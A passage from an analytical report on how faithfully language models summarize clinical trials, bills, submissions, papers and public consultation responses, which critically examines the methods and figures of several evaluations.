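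Williams tested how faithfully GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash could summarize clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers. The sources were the ClinicalTrials.gov records of 200 completed trials, of which 146 concerned cancer, 34 mental health and 20 type 2 diabetes. Each model summarized every trial once for each audience, which made 1,800 summaries. Williams instructed the models to write 150 to 200 words, use only information in the record, and acknowledge missing data instead of filling the gap.

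One annotator then scored 51 of the summaries from 1 (worst) to 3 (best) on the six dimensions of faithfulness. Unsupported claims had the lowest average, 1.55, which means that between 23 and 37 summaries scored a 1 and that the ban on outside information did not work. Factual accuracy was next lowest at 2.29, so wrong or imprecise numbers were common too. Selective reporting (2.71) and statistical integrity (2.73) scored much higher.

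The audience made little difference, though summaries for patients did slightly worse on unsupported claims. But the 51 summaries covered three models and three audiences, with fewer than six for each combination, so the sample could easily have missed a real difference.

Relying on a single annotator is a bigger weakness. Nobody knows whether a second person would have given the same scores, and it is hard to decide what counts as an unsupported claim. In one of Williams's examples, the summary includes a sentence about how a drug works, which the trial record doesn't explain. A strict grader might give that summary a 1, even though a patient might find the sentence the most useful one in the text.

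### Giving the models more to read

As a possible fix, Williams also added ten related abstracts to the prompt for each trial as background. A search program picked them from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. It ranked abstracts by their similarity to the trial record, with a bonus for those that a database of drugs and diseases linked to the trial. This is a form of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model receives passages from a document collection before it answers. The three models then wrote all 1,800 summaries again.

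Williams compared the new versions with the old ones using an entailment checker, a small language model that estimates the probability that the record implies a given sentence. No person scored the new versions. The average estimate rose by 0.0125 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the share of sentences scoring above 0.5 rose by 1.3 percentage points. Both changes were statistically significant (p < 0.0001), but with 1,800 pairs of summaries, even a trivial improvement can be statistically significant.

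It is also unclear what improved. On the 51 annotated summaries, the checker's average estimate correlated at 0.30 with the annotator's overall scores but at only −0.06 with the scores for unsupported claims. The fix may have reduced unsupported claims, the most common fault, or had no effect on them. It may also have increased them, because the ten extra abstracts contain outside material that could end up in the summary. People would have to score the new summaries to find out.

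### Explanations that the source lacks

Trial records and abstracts are written for specialists and rarely define their terms. A lay summary must define them, so it will contain sentences with no counterpart in the source. A claim-by-claim check against the source marks each of these sentences as unsupported, whether it is a correct definition or an invention. That strict standard suits an analyst's summary of a paper, but it works badly for lay summaries because a writer could meet it by leaving out explanations.

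Explanations still need to be checked, because that is where models go wrong. *FactPICO* (2024), an early test of plain-language summaries of medical evidence, counted false additions separately from other errors. It found a trade-off between simplicity and factuality. Of the three models tested, all now obsolete, GPT-4 and Llama-2 made more false additions than Alpaca, a weaker model.

ReLay, the test by Chan and colleagues, handles the problem by sorting the claims first. GPT-4o mini splits each summary into single claims and labels them. A simplification claim restates something in the source abstract, and an explanation claim adds background. GPT-5.2 then checks the simplification claims against the abstract and the explanation claims against five passages retrieved from PubMed. Each claim scores 1 if the evidence fully supports it, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. The two averages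 stay separate:

Faithfulness = sum of scores for simplification claims / number of simplification claims

Factuality = sum of scores for explanation claims / number of explanation claims

Suppose a lay summary of the invented exercise trial makes six simplification claims, of which five are fully supported and one is partly supported. It also makes two explanation claims. The PubMed passages support the first, that falls are a common cause of hip fractures, but not the second, a made-up theory of why balance declines with age.

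Faithfulness = 5.5 / 6 ≈ 0.92

Factuality = 1 / 2 = 0.5

Checking all eight claims against the trial alone would give a score of 5.5 / 8, or 0.69, and the true sentence about hip fractures would lower the score as much as the made-up theory. The separate scores show that the summary reports the trial well but its background needs revision.

An explanation gets a factuality score of 0 when the five passages fail to support it. This can happen to a true statement if the search returns the wrong passages or if the fact is too basic for research papers to spell out, so an overall score of 0.5 doesn't mean that half the explanations are false.

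To test the judge, three medical annotators labeled 77 claims. GPT-5.2's labels matched their majority on 90.9 percent, and the annotators agreed with one another on 86 to 90 percent. These figures are not corrected for chance agreement, which would be high if most of the claims were plainly supported. The judge also labeled whether each summary reinforced a bias against a protected group, but it matched the human majority on only 60 percent of the summaries checked. Pairs of human annotators agreed on 40 to 100 percent, so the bias results are weak evidence.

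### What personalization gained and what it cost

Chan and colleagues built ReLay to study summaries tailored to individual readers. They gave five models either no information about the reader, the reader's answers to a survey about health knowledge and interests, or the same answers rewritten as a first-person life story. The table shows the results for the strongest model and for a small one that anyone can download. "Questions answered" is a score from 0 to 1 for how fully the summary answered the questions the reader had asked about the abstract.

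| Model | Information about the reader | Questions answered | Faithfulness | Factuality | Summaries judged biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | none | 0.43 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | survey answers | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | life story | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | none | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | survey answers | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | life story | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 6.5% |

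With GPT-5.2, tailored summaries answered more of what readers wanted to know. Their faithfulness to the abstract fell a little and their factuality fell a lot, so most of the lost accuracy came from the added explanations. Qwen3-4B's tailored summaries lost a similar amount of accuracy and answered almost no more of what readers wanted to know, although tailoring did bring the text closer to some readers' usual reading level.

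The researchers separately tested whether tailoring helps people understand, using 50 lay readers. Each reader first read three summaries written by experts at Cochrane, an organization that publishes reviews of medical evidence. For three other reviews, each reader asked a GPT-5.2 chatbot at least three questions about the abstract, and the model then used the conversation to write a summary tailored to that reader. After each summary, readers took a short test in which they had to select all the correct answers.

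Readers averaged 9.03 out of 12 points with the expert summaries and 9.83 with the tailored ones, a gain of 0.80 (95 percent confidence interval 0.21 to 1.39). Twenty-seven readers did better with the tailored summaries and 13 did worse. But some of the gain could have come from practice, since the expert summaries always came first, from the tailored summaries being shorter (285 words on average, against 398), or from the time readers had already spent discussing the abstract. The gain also can't be compared directly with the drawback shown in the table, because those scores are for summaries tailored from profiles, which these readers didn't see.

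One of the readers who did worse was reading about programs to improve children's diet and exercise in childcare. The review found that these programs made little or no difference. The chatbot described what such programs often include, and the reader then chose answers that contradicted the review. The plausible background seems to have crowded out the finding.

### Testing understanding instead of asking for opinions

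The readers in ReLay also rated each summary, but their ratings were unrelated to their test scores. This is a problem for the many studies that judge lay summaries by ratings or readability formulas. Models do well on such measures. *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews* (Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker, 2025) compared 18 summaries by the model with 18 by people, and Chan and colleagues cite the results as evidence that models can match human writers on readability and informativeness.

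In *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) used both ratings and a test. They took 50 biomedical abstracts that already had human-written lay summaries and had GPT-4 write six more summaries of each abstract, using different instructions. The readers were 150 Americans without medical training, recruited online, who didn't know who had written each summary. They answered three multiple-choice questions about the study's purpose, methods and results. The questions were the same for every version of the summary.

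Readers rated the GPT-4 summaries about as highly as the human-written ones, and three readability formulas scored them as easier to read. But readers answered significantly more questions correctly after reading the human-written summaries. The data are noisy, because the comparison between human and GPT-4 summaries used all 1,346 complete responses, and only 459 remained once the researchers excluded people who failed an attention check or were unusually fast or slow. The paper's discussion section also states that readers remembered significantly more from the human-written summaries, but its results section reports no significant difference in recall, so a model that summarized the discussion faithfully would repeat the error.

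A much larger experiment favored the model, but it compared the model's text with the original. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025), all at Google, randomly assigned 4,563 people to read passages in their original form, as rewritten by Gemini 1.5 Flash, or both. The 31 passages came from six fields, and each had two five-option questions. The researchers wrote the questions without seeing the rewrites, and they excluded people with a background in the subject.

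Readers of the originals answered 44.3 percent of the questions correctly and readers of the rewrites 48.2 percent, a gain of 3.9 points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 6.3). The gain was similar when people had to answer from memory. For passages from biomedical papers, the gain was 14.6 points (8.7 to 20.6), the largest of any field. That result comes from only five passages, and the interval reflects variation between readers, so it doesn't show how much the gain would change with other passages. Readers of the rewrites also felt more confident, even in fields where accuracy rose little, so the researchers warned against using confidence as a measure of comprehension.

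Scores on such a test don't show that the text is faithful. The largest gain on any question, 38 points, was for a passage about a lung disease described in the original as "increasingly recognized". In the rewrite, it is a condition "that's becoming more common". This is a new claim, because doctors can recognize a disease more often without it becoming more common. The question was about what happens to patients' lungs, so readers could answer it correctly while learning something false about how common the disease is becoming.

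The results of a comprehension test depend on its questions. ISRCTN's *Which works better* (2025), an entry in a registry of clinical studies, describes a more demanding plan from the University of Galway. Readers answer ten questions about each summary of a Cochrane review, including some on harms and on the limitations and certainty of the evidence. The plan counts the AI-assisted summaries as good enough if comprehension is no more than 10 percent worse than with human-written ones. Experts revise each AI draft up to three times before the study's readers see it, so the study tests a supervised process rather than what a patient would get from a chatbot.

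### When the abstract itself misleads

A lay summary can be easy to understand and match its abstract but still mislead readers about the trial if the abstract contains spin. Researchers use "spin" to mean reporting that makes a treatment look better than the evidence allows, for example by presenting a null result favorably. A report may omit a disappointing outcome, add one that looks better, or give a secondary outcome the prominence that belongs to the primary one (the result the trial was mainly designed to measure). *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026) cites manual audits that found spin in 47 to 71 percent of abstracts of trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis, depending on the medical field.

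Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, tested whether spin sways language models. They used 30 abstracts of cancer trials with null primary results, each paired with a version that Boutron and colleagues had rewritten without spin for a 2014 study of human experts. In one trial, 400 women with advanced breast cancer received treatment A or B, and the primary outcome was the time until the cancer got worse. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which this happened, was 0.92, with a confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.14, so the rate under A could have been anything from 26 percent lower to 14 percent higher than under B. The original abstract concluded that A was "at least as effective" as B, with results "slightly favoring" it. The neutral version concluded that A "was not more effective" and reported another null result that the original had left out.

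The researchers asked 22 models to rate from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. On average, the models' ratings were 3.38 points higher for spun abstracts than for neutral ones. Boutron and colleagues' experts had answered the same question, and their ratings were 0.71 points higher for the spun abstracts. Every model showed a larger difference than the experts did.

Some of the models were good at spotting spin when asked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly classified 97 percent of the abstracts, though the average was 67 percent and guessing would give 50. Even the models that were best at detecting spin rated the spun versions higher.

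Each model then rewrote the abstracts at a fifth-grade reading level, and three models rated the treatments from these summaries alone. The spin survived the rewriting, and treatments scored higher when the summary came from a spun abstract, by 2.47 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the rater, 3.59 with GPT-4o mini and 4.32 with OpenBioLLM 70B, a medical model. The difference depended more on which model rated the treatments than on which wrote the summary. No lay readers took part and the raters were easily swayed, so it is unknown how far the summaries would mislead patients.

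Comparing a summary with the abstract won't reveal spin that the summary repeats from the abstract. Checking the summary against the trial's registry record, as Williams did, offers some protection because the record lists the primary outcomes and results separately from the authors' interpretation in the journal.

Prompting reduced the effect of spin but did not remove it. When Yun and colleagues told the models to decide whether an abstract contained spin before rating the treatment, the average difference fell from 3.38 points to 1.14. They repeated the work on 150 abstracts from orthopedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, with neutral versions written by GPT-4o. The initial difference there was smaller (1.99), and asking for the verdict first reduced it less than it had for the cancer trials. Giving the models their own earlier verdicts had no effect, while giving them the correct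 verdicts cut the difference to 1.05. The researchers tested these prompts on the ratings but not on the lay summaries, and all 22 models were from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 or older. It remains to be tested whether a current model, told to look for spin first, would write a summary that gives patients a more accurate idea of the result.

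## Staff judging summaries of bills, submissions and papers

Some institutions employ people to write summaries, so they already have a standard for publishing them. When these institutions test a language model, their staff can judge whether its summaries meet that standard. This judgment is useful in practice, but it is harder to interpret than a count of unsupported claims.

The US Congressional Research Service (CRS) provides Congress with nonpartisan research and writes the bill summaries on Congress.gov. On June 25, 2026, its director, Karen Donfried, told a House committee that CRS had tested six models on about 1,000 bills over two years. She testified that less than 3 percent of the results met the service's standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met* (2026). The figure "stunned" the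 lawmakers, and one of them, Julie Johnson of Texas, took it as a warning against "a false sense of security" about the accuracy of AI in general.

### Fewer than 90 summaries out of 3,000

Legis1, a news service that covers Congress, put the number of summaries at 3,000, or about three for each of the 1,000 bills. Robert Newlen, the acting Librarian of Congress, had given the same total in written testimony to a Senate subcommittee six weeks earlier. According to Newlen's *Fiscal 2027 Budget Request* (2026), less than 3 percent of those summaries were acceptable, which means CRS accepted fewer than 90. Six models summarizing every bill would have produced 6,000 summaries, so some models must have skipped some bills.

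The combined figure could hide large differences between models. Suppose each of the six wrote 500 summaries. The combined figure would be the same whether just under 3 percent of every model's summaries passed, or almost 18 percent of one model's passed and none of the others' did. In the second case, CRS would have good reason to drop five models and keep working with the sixth.

Neither Newlen's testimony nor the press accounts of the hearing identify the models, some of which may have been old. In March 2024 Newlen, then interim director of CRS, told another House panel that the service was developing five models for bill summaries and hoped to use them "soon", according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Models to Help Summarize Bills Being Developed in Congress* (2024). If the two years of testing began around then, the first models came from the generation of GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2. Without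 names and dates, readers can't tell whether the later models did better than the earlier ones.

The public accounts are just as unclear about the grading. They omit the rubric, the prompts, the number of graders, how often the graders agreed, and whether they knew that a model had written the text. They also don't identify the most common errors. Those matter because a model that invents provisions needs a different remedy from one that describes a bill correctly but leaves out its most important section.

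There is no human baseline either. CRS published 5,407 bill summaries in fiscal 2025, according to the Library of Congress' *Fiscal 2027 Budget Justification* (2026), but nobody has reported how many of the CRS analysts' first drafts would have passed the same test. Their pass rate is probably far above 3 percent, since they write summaries for a living, but it is unlikely to be 100 percent.

### What an all-or-nothing pass rate hides

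Legis1 opened its report by saying that less than 3 percent of the summaries met CRS's "accuracy standards". Donfried's description was broader, with accuracy as only one of four standards. The testimony suggests that a summary had to meet all four, in which case an accurate but incoherent summary would also have failed.

The effect of combining standards is large. Suppose a summary has the same chance, p, of meeting each standard, and that meeting one makes it neither more nor less likely to meet another. The chance of meeting all four is then p multiplied by itself four times:

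Overall pass rate = p × p × p × p = p⁴

0.42⁴ ≈ 0.03

0.90⁴ ≈ 0.66

So a model that met each standard 42 percent of the time would pass overall on about 3 percent of its summaries. Even a model that met each standard 90 percent of the time would fail on a third of them.

The standards probably aren't independent, because a summary that misreads a bill is likely to be both inaccurate and irrelevant. Very different models could have an overall rate of 3 percent, depending on how their failures overlap. The table assumes equal pass rates for all four standards.

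| How the failures overlap | Pass rate on each standard |
|---|---|
| A summary that fails one standard fails all four | 3% |
| The standards are independent | about 42% |
| Each failing summary fails exactly one standard | about 76% |

If the pass rates for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity aren't equal, the accuracy rate could be anywhere from 3 to 100 percent. It would be 3 percent if every summary that failed contained an inaccuracy, and 100 percent if they all failed only on another criterion, such as relevance. The 3 percent therefore can't be read as an accuracy rate. CRS could show the actual rate by publishing the four pass rates separately.

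Staff can count a summary as accurate only if every claim in it is right. If a model writes bill summaries that make 20 claims each, and each claim independently has a 95 percent chance of being right, about 36 percent of the summaries (0.95²⁰) will have no errors. A claim-by-claim check would give this model a score of 95 percent, but an editor who rejects any summary with an error would reject almost two thirds of its work. Real errors tend to cluster in the same summaries, so more summaries would be free of errors than this calculation suggests.

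The strict rate is the right one for an institution that wants to publish summaries without editing them. People rely on an official bill summary to learn what the bill would do, and nineteen correct statements don't make up for a wrong one about who would have to pay. But it is a poor guide to whether a model is useful for first drafts. A summary fails whether it contains a wrong date, which an analyst can correct in a minute, or an invented provision, which may mean starting again. To find out whether the drafts save work, CRS would have to time analysts correcting them and compare that with the time it takes to write a summary from scratch. Newlen says CRS has estimated the efficiency gains from its new plan, but gives no figures.

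### Automating the steps around the summary

"Maybe AI can't help us produce a bill summary out of the gate," Donfried told the lawmakers, in an exchange published by the Committee on House Administration. CRS therefore listed the steps its analysts go through and looked for ones that software could take over. One of the first steps is deciding which bills to summarize. CRS gives priority to bills about to reach the floor of the House or Senate, and Donfried thought an AI tool could identify those and alert the analysts.

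Flagging bills likely to reach the floor is a more modest use of a model than writing summaries, and mistakes are easier to catch. An analyst who opens a wrongly flagged bill will probably notice the error, whereas a misstated provision in a fluent summary may go unnoticed. Missed bills are a more serious problem, though staff could check the tool's list against the floor schedule Congress publishes. But FedScoop reported that CRS mostly needs help with the backlog of bills that never reach the floor, and a tool that doesn't write summaries would help with those only by freeing up analysts' time.

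CRS still wants models to write the summaries. The Library has asked Congress for $5.4 million for an AI platform, of which $1.6 million would go to CRS, along with five new positions. Donfried told the committee that the platform would let CRS train a model on legislative data, which "sets us up for then producing bill summaries". Whether this training would help depends on why the earlier summaries failed. It might teach a model legislative drafting conventions and CRS's house style, but it's less clear that it would stop a model from leaving out an important exception.

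Newlen and Donfried both cited the 3 percent while asking for this money. A poor result from public models strengthens the case for a special one, which is a reason to want the details of the test, though not to think the figure is wrong. The Library has also warned that the plan will very likely become obsolete if work doesn't begin in fiscal 2027, because models are changing so fast. By the same reasoning, the test results that led to the plan are likely to become outdated too.

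CRS and the Library's technology office plan to compare ChatGPT, Claude, Google AI, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot in fiscal 2027, and Legis1 reported that the evaluation will last 12 months. The companies behind these products regularly replace the underlying models. A score for ChatGPT averaged over a year could therefore combine several models of different quality, so CRS will need to record the version and date for every summary it grades.

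CRS already uses AI to summarize public comments on proposed regulations, with a tool it deployed in fiscal 2025. The British government has built its consultation tools for a similar task. Congressional offices are also using AI to write summaries without waiting for CRS. The day before the hearing, a summary of an amendment by Representative Anna Paulina Luna turned out to contain the phrase "Claude responded".

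### A blind comparison at an Australian regulator

A much smaller trial in Australia included a human baseline, which CRS's figures lack. In early 2024 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial services, worked with Amazon Web Services to test whether a model could summarize public submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consulting firms. After trying several models, the team chose Llama2-70B, which Meta had released in July 2023.

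The model's instructions were to report what each submission recommended, where it mentioned ASIC and where it called for more regulation, with context and page references. ASIC employees summarized the same submissions from similar instructions. Cam Wilson (2024) reported in *AI worse than humans in every way at summarising information*, an article for the Australian news site Crikey, that the final comparison covered five submissions.

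Five reviewers then scored the summaries without knowing who or what had written them. They graded coherence and length, and how well each summary covered the recommendations, the mentions of ASIC and the calls for regulation. Nobody had told them that the exercise involved AI, though three later said they had suspected it. The employees' summaries earned 81 percent of the available points, and the model's earned 47 percent. The employees did better on every criterion and for every submission.

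ASIC's 47 percent and CRS's 3 percent measure different things. ASIC's figure is a share of points, and a summary could earn some of them for coherence and length even if it got the substance wrong. The model could therefore have scored 47 percent without producing a single summary that ASIC found fit to use. The summaries CRS rejected might have earned more than half the points on a scale like ASIC's.

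The reviewers' comments are more informative than the total. They complained that the model's summaries lost nuance and context, focused on side issues, left out relevant points and sometimes included wrong information. The model also had trouble with page references, and its largest deficit was in finding mentions of ASIC. Some of this probably reflects a technical limit. Llama 2 could take in only about 4,000 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 3,000 English words, so it could not process a long submission whole. Splitting a document can easily lose the information about where a passage came from and how it relates to the rest. Today's leading models can read hundreds of pages at once, but they may still pick out the wrong passages.

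The reviewers also thought such summaries could create extra work, because someone would have to check them against submissions that often made their points more clearly. This objection applies whatever the summaries scored. Without a page reference, a reader may have to search the whole document to verify a claim that could otherwise be checked in seconds.

Five submissions are enough to suggest that the employees summarized better than the model. If the two had been equally good, the employees would have won all five comparisons by luck only about 3 percent of the time (0.5⁵ = 1/32). But five submissions are too few to establish how large the gap was, or how the model would have done on other kinds of documents. Crikey's headline writer turned this result about one model and one inquiry into a general claim by using the present tense and referring only to "AI". Peters and Chin-Yee counted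 the same kind of broadening in chatbots' summaries of medical research.

### ChatGPT in the *Science* press office

The press office of the journal *Science* ran a longer test. Its writers prepare short, plain summaries of new papers for journalists. From December 2023 to December 2024, they had ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of the chatbot, summarize up to two papers a week, 64 in total, using three prompts of varying detail for each. The writers who had already summarized a paper for the press package then judged ChatGPT's summaries of it.

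The writers answered two main questions about each summary on a scale from 1 to 5. The average score was 2.26 for whether the summary could blend in with the office's own and 2.14 for whether it was compelling. Only one summary received a 5 on either question, and the writers gave a 1 thirty times.

Neither question was about accuracy, although these scores have circulated as evidence that ChatGPT is inaccurate. An error-free summary could score 2 for being dull or for not following the office's usual structure, and a lively, inaccurate one could score higher if the writer missed the mistake. The scores measure how well the model imitated one office's house style, which matters to that office but is of little use to other readers deciding whether to trust the content.

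The writers reported that ChatGPT sometimes confused correlation with causation and often left out context, such as the known drawbacks of a technology. They found it fairly good at restating what a paper contained but weak at explaining methods, limitations and wider implications. It also had difficulty with papers that reported several results. It tended to overuse words like "groundbreaking", though this improved when a prompt asked it to avoid them. The writers concluded that its summaries needed so much fact-checking that they would save little or no effort. They did not publish a count of errors per summary, so nobody can compare these complaints with the error rates in other tests.

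The scores are hard to generalize because the writers knew that ChatGPT had produced the summaries and were comparing them with their own work. The press office acknowledged that it could not rule out bias, and journalists may well be hard on a tool that could replace them. Bias is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because ASIC's reviewers also preferred the human work, and they did not know that a model had written some of the summaries. The press office's writers had also already studied each paper closely, so they were better placed than most graders to notice what was missing.

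They also deliberately chose difficult papers, including ones with heavy jargon, controversial findings or unusual formats, so the average score will probably be lower than it would be for everything the journal publishes. The model behind ChatGPT Plus also changed during the year, and all the versions available then are now out of date.

### When experts prefer the model's answer

Experts have also reached the opposite judgment. *Synthesizing scientific literature with retrieval-augmented language models* (Asai, He and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes OpenScholar, a system that answers questions about scientific literature. It searches 45 million open-access papers for relevant passages and drafts an answer with citations. The model then criticizes its draft, searches again if something is missing, and revises.

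The researchers asked scientists to compare OpenScholar's answers with answers that other experts had written to the same questions. The scientists preferred OpenScholar's answer 51 percent of the time when it ran on a small model with 8 billion parameters, which is practically a tie, and 70 percent of the time when it ran on GPT-4o. They preferred the answer from GPT-4o without the search system only 32 percent of the time.

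Several differences could explain why these results look so much better than those from ASIC and *Science*. OpenScholar had a search system built for the task, and its graders chose the more useful answer to a research question rather than checking whether a text met an institution's requirements for publication. The human writers also faced a different task. An ASIC employee summarizing one submission can read all of it, but a scientist answering a broad question can't read every relevant paper, so a program that searches millions of them has an advantage. The graders preferred OpenScholar mainly because its answers covered more.

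The model's answers were also longer than the experts', which makes the preference harder to interpret. Suppose two experts list ten key facts for a question. A short human answer makes 8 claims, all correct, and covers 5 of the key facts. A long machine answer makes 20 claims, 18 of them correct, and covers 8 of the key facts.

| | Human answer | Machine answer |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 8 / 8 = 100% | 18 / 20 = 90% |
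| Recall | 5 / 10 = 50% | 8 / 10 = 80% |
| Wrong claims | 0 | 2 |

A scientist looking for leads could reasonably prefer the machine's answer, since its extra coverage is useful and anyone who follows the citations will probably find the two errors. An official who plans to copy a paragraph into a briefing might be better off with the human's answer. If 70 percent of graders prefer the machine's answer, we learn which answer they found more useful overall, but not how many errors they accepted for the extra coverage or whether they noticed any.

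A preference also shows only which summary graders liked better. If two summaries both omit the fractures in the invented exercise trial, graders will still choose one, perhaps because it is better organized. And if the human answers in a test are hasty or incomplete, a model can win every comparison without being good enough to publish. CRS instead asked whether a summary met a fixed standard.

Expert preference is still useful evidence. Specialists will usually reject an answer that gets the basics of their field wrong, and they can notice a missing line of research that a claim-by-claim check would miss. But they are less likely to verify every reference while comparing two long answers. Asai and colleagues therefore measured citations separately, and found that GPT-4o without the search system made up 78 to 90 percent of its references when asked to cite recent literature in fields such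 as computer science and biomedicine. When scientists compared that model's answers with answers written by human experts, they still preferred the model's almost a third of the time.

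## Public consultation responses sorted into themes

Governments often ask the public to comment on a proposal before deciding on it. The British government runs about 600 of these consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses, according to the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025). Traditionally, a team reads a sample of the responses, lists the recurring points (the "themes"), and then reads every response and marks which themes it mentions. Officials write the consultation report from these counts.

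Two government tools now use language models for most of this work. Consult comes from the Incubator for AI, a team of government engineers. According to the UK government's digital roadmap, Consult has supported 38 live consultations in ten departments, and the government plans to offer it to all central departments from 2027, subject to further testing. The Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) comes from the Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute for AI and data science.

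### From responses to counts

Suppose a town council proposes closing its high street to cars. One resident writes, "I'd support this if ambulances can still get through, but the buses are late already and my mother needs the disabled parking." Both tools would handle this response, and thousands of others, in three steps:

1. Theme generation. A model reads the responses in batches and lists the points they make, then merges the duplicates. CAT does this several times with the responses in a different random order, which produces a more varied list. It also lists "golden insights", rare points that may matter for policy.
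2. Human review. Officials read the proposed themes alongside some of the responses, and reword, merge, split, delete or add themes.
3. Theme mapping. A model takes one response at a time and marks which of the approved themes it mentions. CAT runs several models and keeps a theme only if most of them mark it.

The first version of CAT used Google's Gemini models. Consult used GPT-4o in May 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's official record, *DSIT: Consult* (2025). The evaluations of the two tools don't give exact model versions.

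Since the output is a set of labels, evaluators can score it with precision, recall and F1. The Incubator for AI gives the example of a response that Consult labels with themes A and B and a reviewer labels with A, B and C:

Precision = 2 / 2 = 1

Recall = 2 / 3 ≈ 0.67

F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.67 / (1 + 0.67) ≈ 0.8

The evaluators average these scores over all the responses. F1 would also be 0.8 if Consult had chosen A, B and C and the reviewer had accepted only A and B, so the score doesn't show whether a tool tends to miss themes or to add wrong ones. If Consult misses C, and C is the disabled parking on the high street, it still scores 0.8 despite missing what may be the response's most important point.

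### Two tests of the same tool

The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (December 2025) is especially useful because it tested CAT in two ways. In the blind test, people analyzed the responses without seeing CAT's output, and the evaluators compared the two analyses. In the live test, officials corrected CAT's output, and the evaluators compared the original with the corrected version.

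| | Blind test | Live test |
|---|---|---|
| Theme generation: recall | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Theme generation: precision | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Theme mapping: recall | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Theme mapping: precision | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Theme mapping: F1 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Theme mapping: Cohen's kappa | 0.71 | 0.91 |

The blind test covered 11 questions and about 9,100 responses. CAT found 124 of the 165 themes that people had found, with recall between 0.57 and 0.85 depending on the question. Half of CAT's themes matched none of the human ones. The department says that people may have missed these themes or thought them too minor to list, or that CAT may have made them up, but it did not check which. An LLM judge decided which themes matched, with an F1 of 0.8 against human decisions.

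The live test of theme generation covered 32 questions and 198,000 responses. For mapping, social researchers checked 720 responses to seven questions. They reported that CAT sometimes "read too much between the lines", assigning a theme the response only hinted at, and occasionally got a respondent's attitude wrong.

It matters which mapping score is more accurate, because the department recommends that people always review the themes but treats a formal review of the mapping as optional. Without that review, CAT's mapping errors end up in the counts.

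### Why the live scores are higher

The mapping results of the two tests differ almost entirely in precision. In the blind test, CAT assigned many themes that people had not. Reviewers in the live test could have removed such themes but rarely did.

One possible reason is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a starting point. A reviewer who sees a plausible theme already ticked may leave it, even if they would not have chosen it unprompted. The department acknowledges this risk. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found this effect in an experiment with 410 crowdworkers, who produced more than 7,000 annotations. Those who saw a model's suggestions moved strongly toward them and felt more confident, but worked no faster. When the researchers graded the models against these assisted labels instead of independent ones, their F1 scores rose by as much as 0.56 for some labels. Policy staff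 know their subject better than crowdworkers do and may be harder to sway.

The CAT evaluation may show the same effect on a small scale, without any AI. Two of the department's researchers independently coded 50 responses to one question, and their kappa was 0.77. For two other questions, each researcher coded one alone and then reviewed a tenth of the other's work, and their agreement score was 0.99. They agreed far more when checking each other's labels than when coding independently, although the questions were different and the reviewed samples had only about 20 responses each.

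Noisy human coding would produce the same pattern. Someone who codes hundreds of responses against a list of 20 themes will miss some themes. If CAT correctly assigns a theme that the person missed, the blind test counts it as CAT's error, whereas a live reviewer can see that the label is right. Much of the human coding in the blind test was noisy. For eight of the 11 questions, three crowdworkers labeled each response and the majority decided, so a theme that only one of them noticed was lost. CAT's mapping F1 averaged about 0.72 on these eight questions and 0.82 on the three that the department's own researchers had coded.

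The blind and live tests also used different material. No question appeared in both mapping tests, and the live mapping questions came from a consultation on driving-test bookings and a survey of residents of Kharkiv, Ukraine. The department also upgraded CAT's models for some of the live consultations and thinks this probably raised their scores. Both tests of theme generation included questions from one source, a call for ideas on national transport strategy. For that source, recall averaged 0.75 over three questions in the blind test and 0.84 over 19 questions in the live test, a gap of 9 points, compared with 15 overall. Some of the overall gap therefore probably comes from the material or the models, though the blind test used only 200 responses per question from this source and the live test used about 2,300.

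A better experiment could separate these explanations. It would use one set of responses, one list of themes and one version of CAT, which would rule out differences in material or models. The evaluators would randomly assign reviewers to code from scratch, to correct CAT's labels, or to correct a copy of those labels with deliberate mistakes added. If reviewers left most of the added mistakes alone, anchoring would be a serious problem. Experts who didn't know where each label came from would then settle disagreements between CAT and the reviewers who coded from scratch. If the experts mostly sided with CAT, noisy human coding would explain much of the gap. Without such a test, the safest reading is that the blind F1 of 0.75 is somewhat too low and the live F1 of 0.93 somewhat too high.

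### Human disagreement as a baseline

Two people who code the same responses seldom agree completely, so no tool can be expected to match a person perfectly. The Department for Transport therefore compared CAT's agreement with human coders to the coders' agreement with one another, and concluded that CAT's was generally similar or higher. The kappas below come from the questions for which the department had both figures.

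| Questions | Human coders | Kappa between people | Kappa between CAT and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kharkiv survey (1 question) | social researchers, correcting CAT's labels in the comparison with CAT | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Transport strategy (1 question) | two department researchers, blind to CAT | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Test surveys (8 questions) | crowdworkers, blind to CAT | 0.34 to 0.54 | 0.37 to 0.56 |

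CAT clearly beat the human baseline only on the question where the reviewers had seen its answers. It was slightly ahead of the crowdworkers on all eight of their questions, but they were a weak baseline. CAT did clearly worse than professional researchers on the one question they had coded independently. That comparison used only 50 responses, but it is the most relevant one for a department considering replacing its own analysts.

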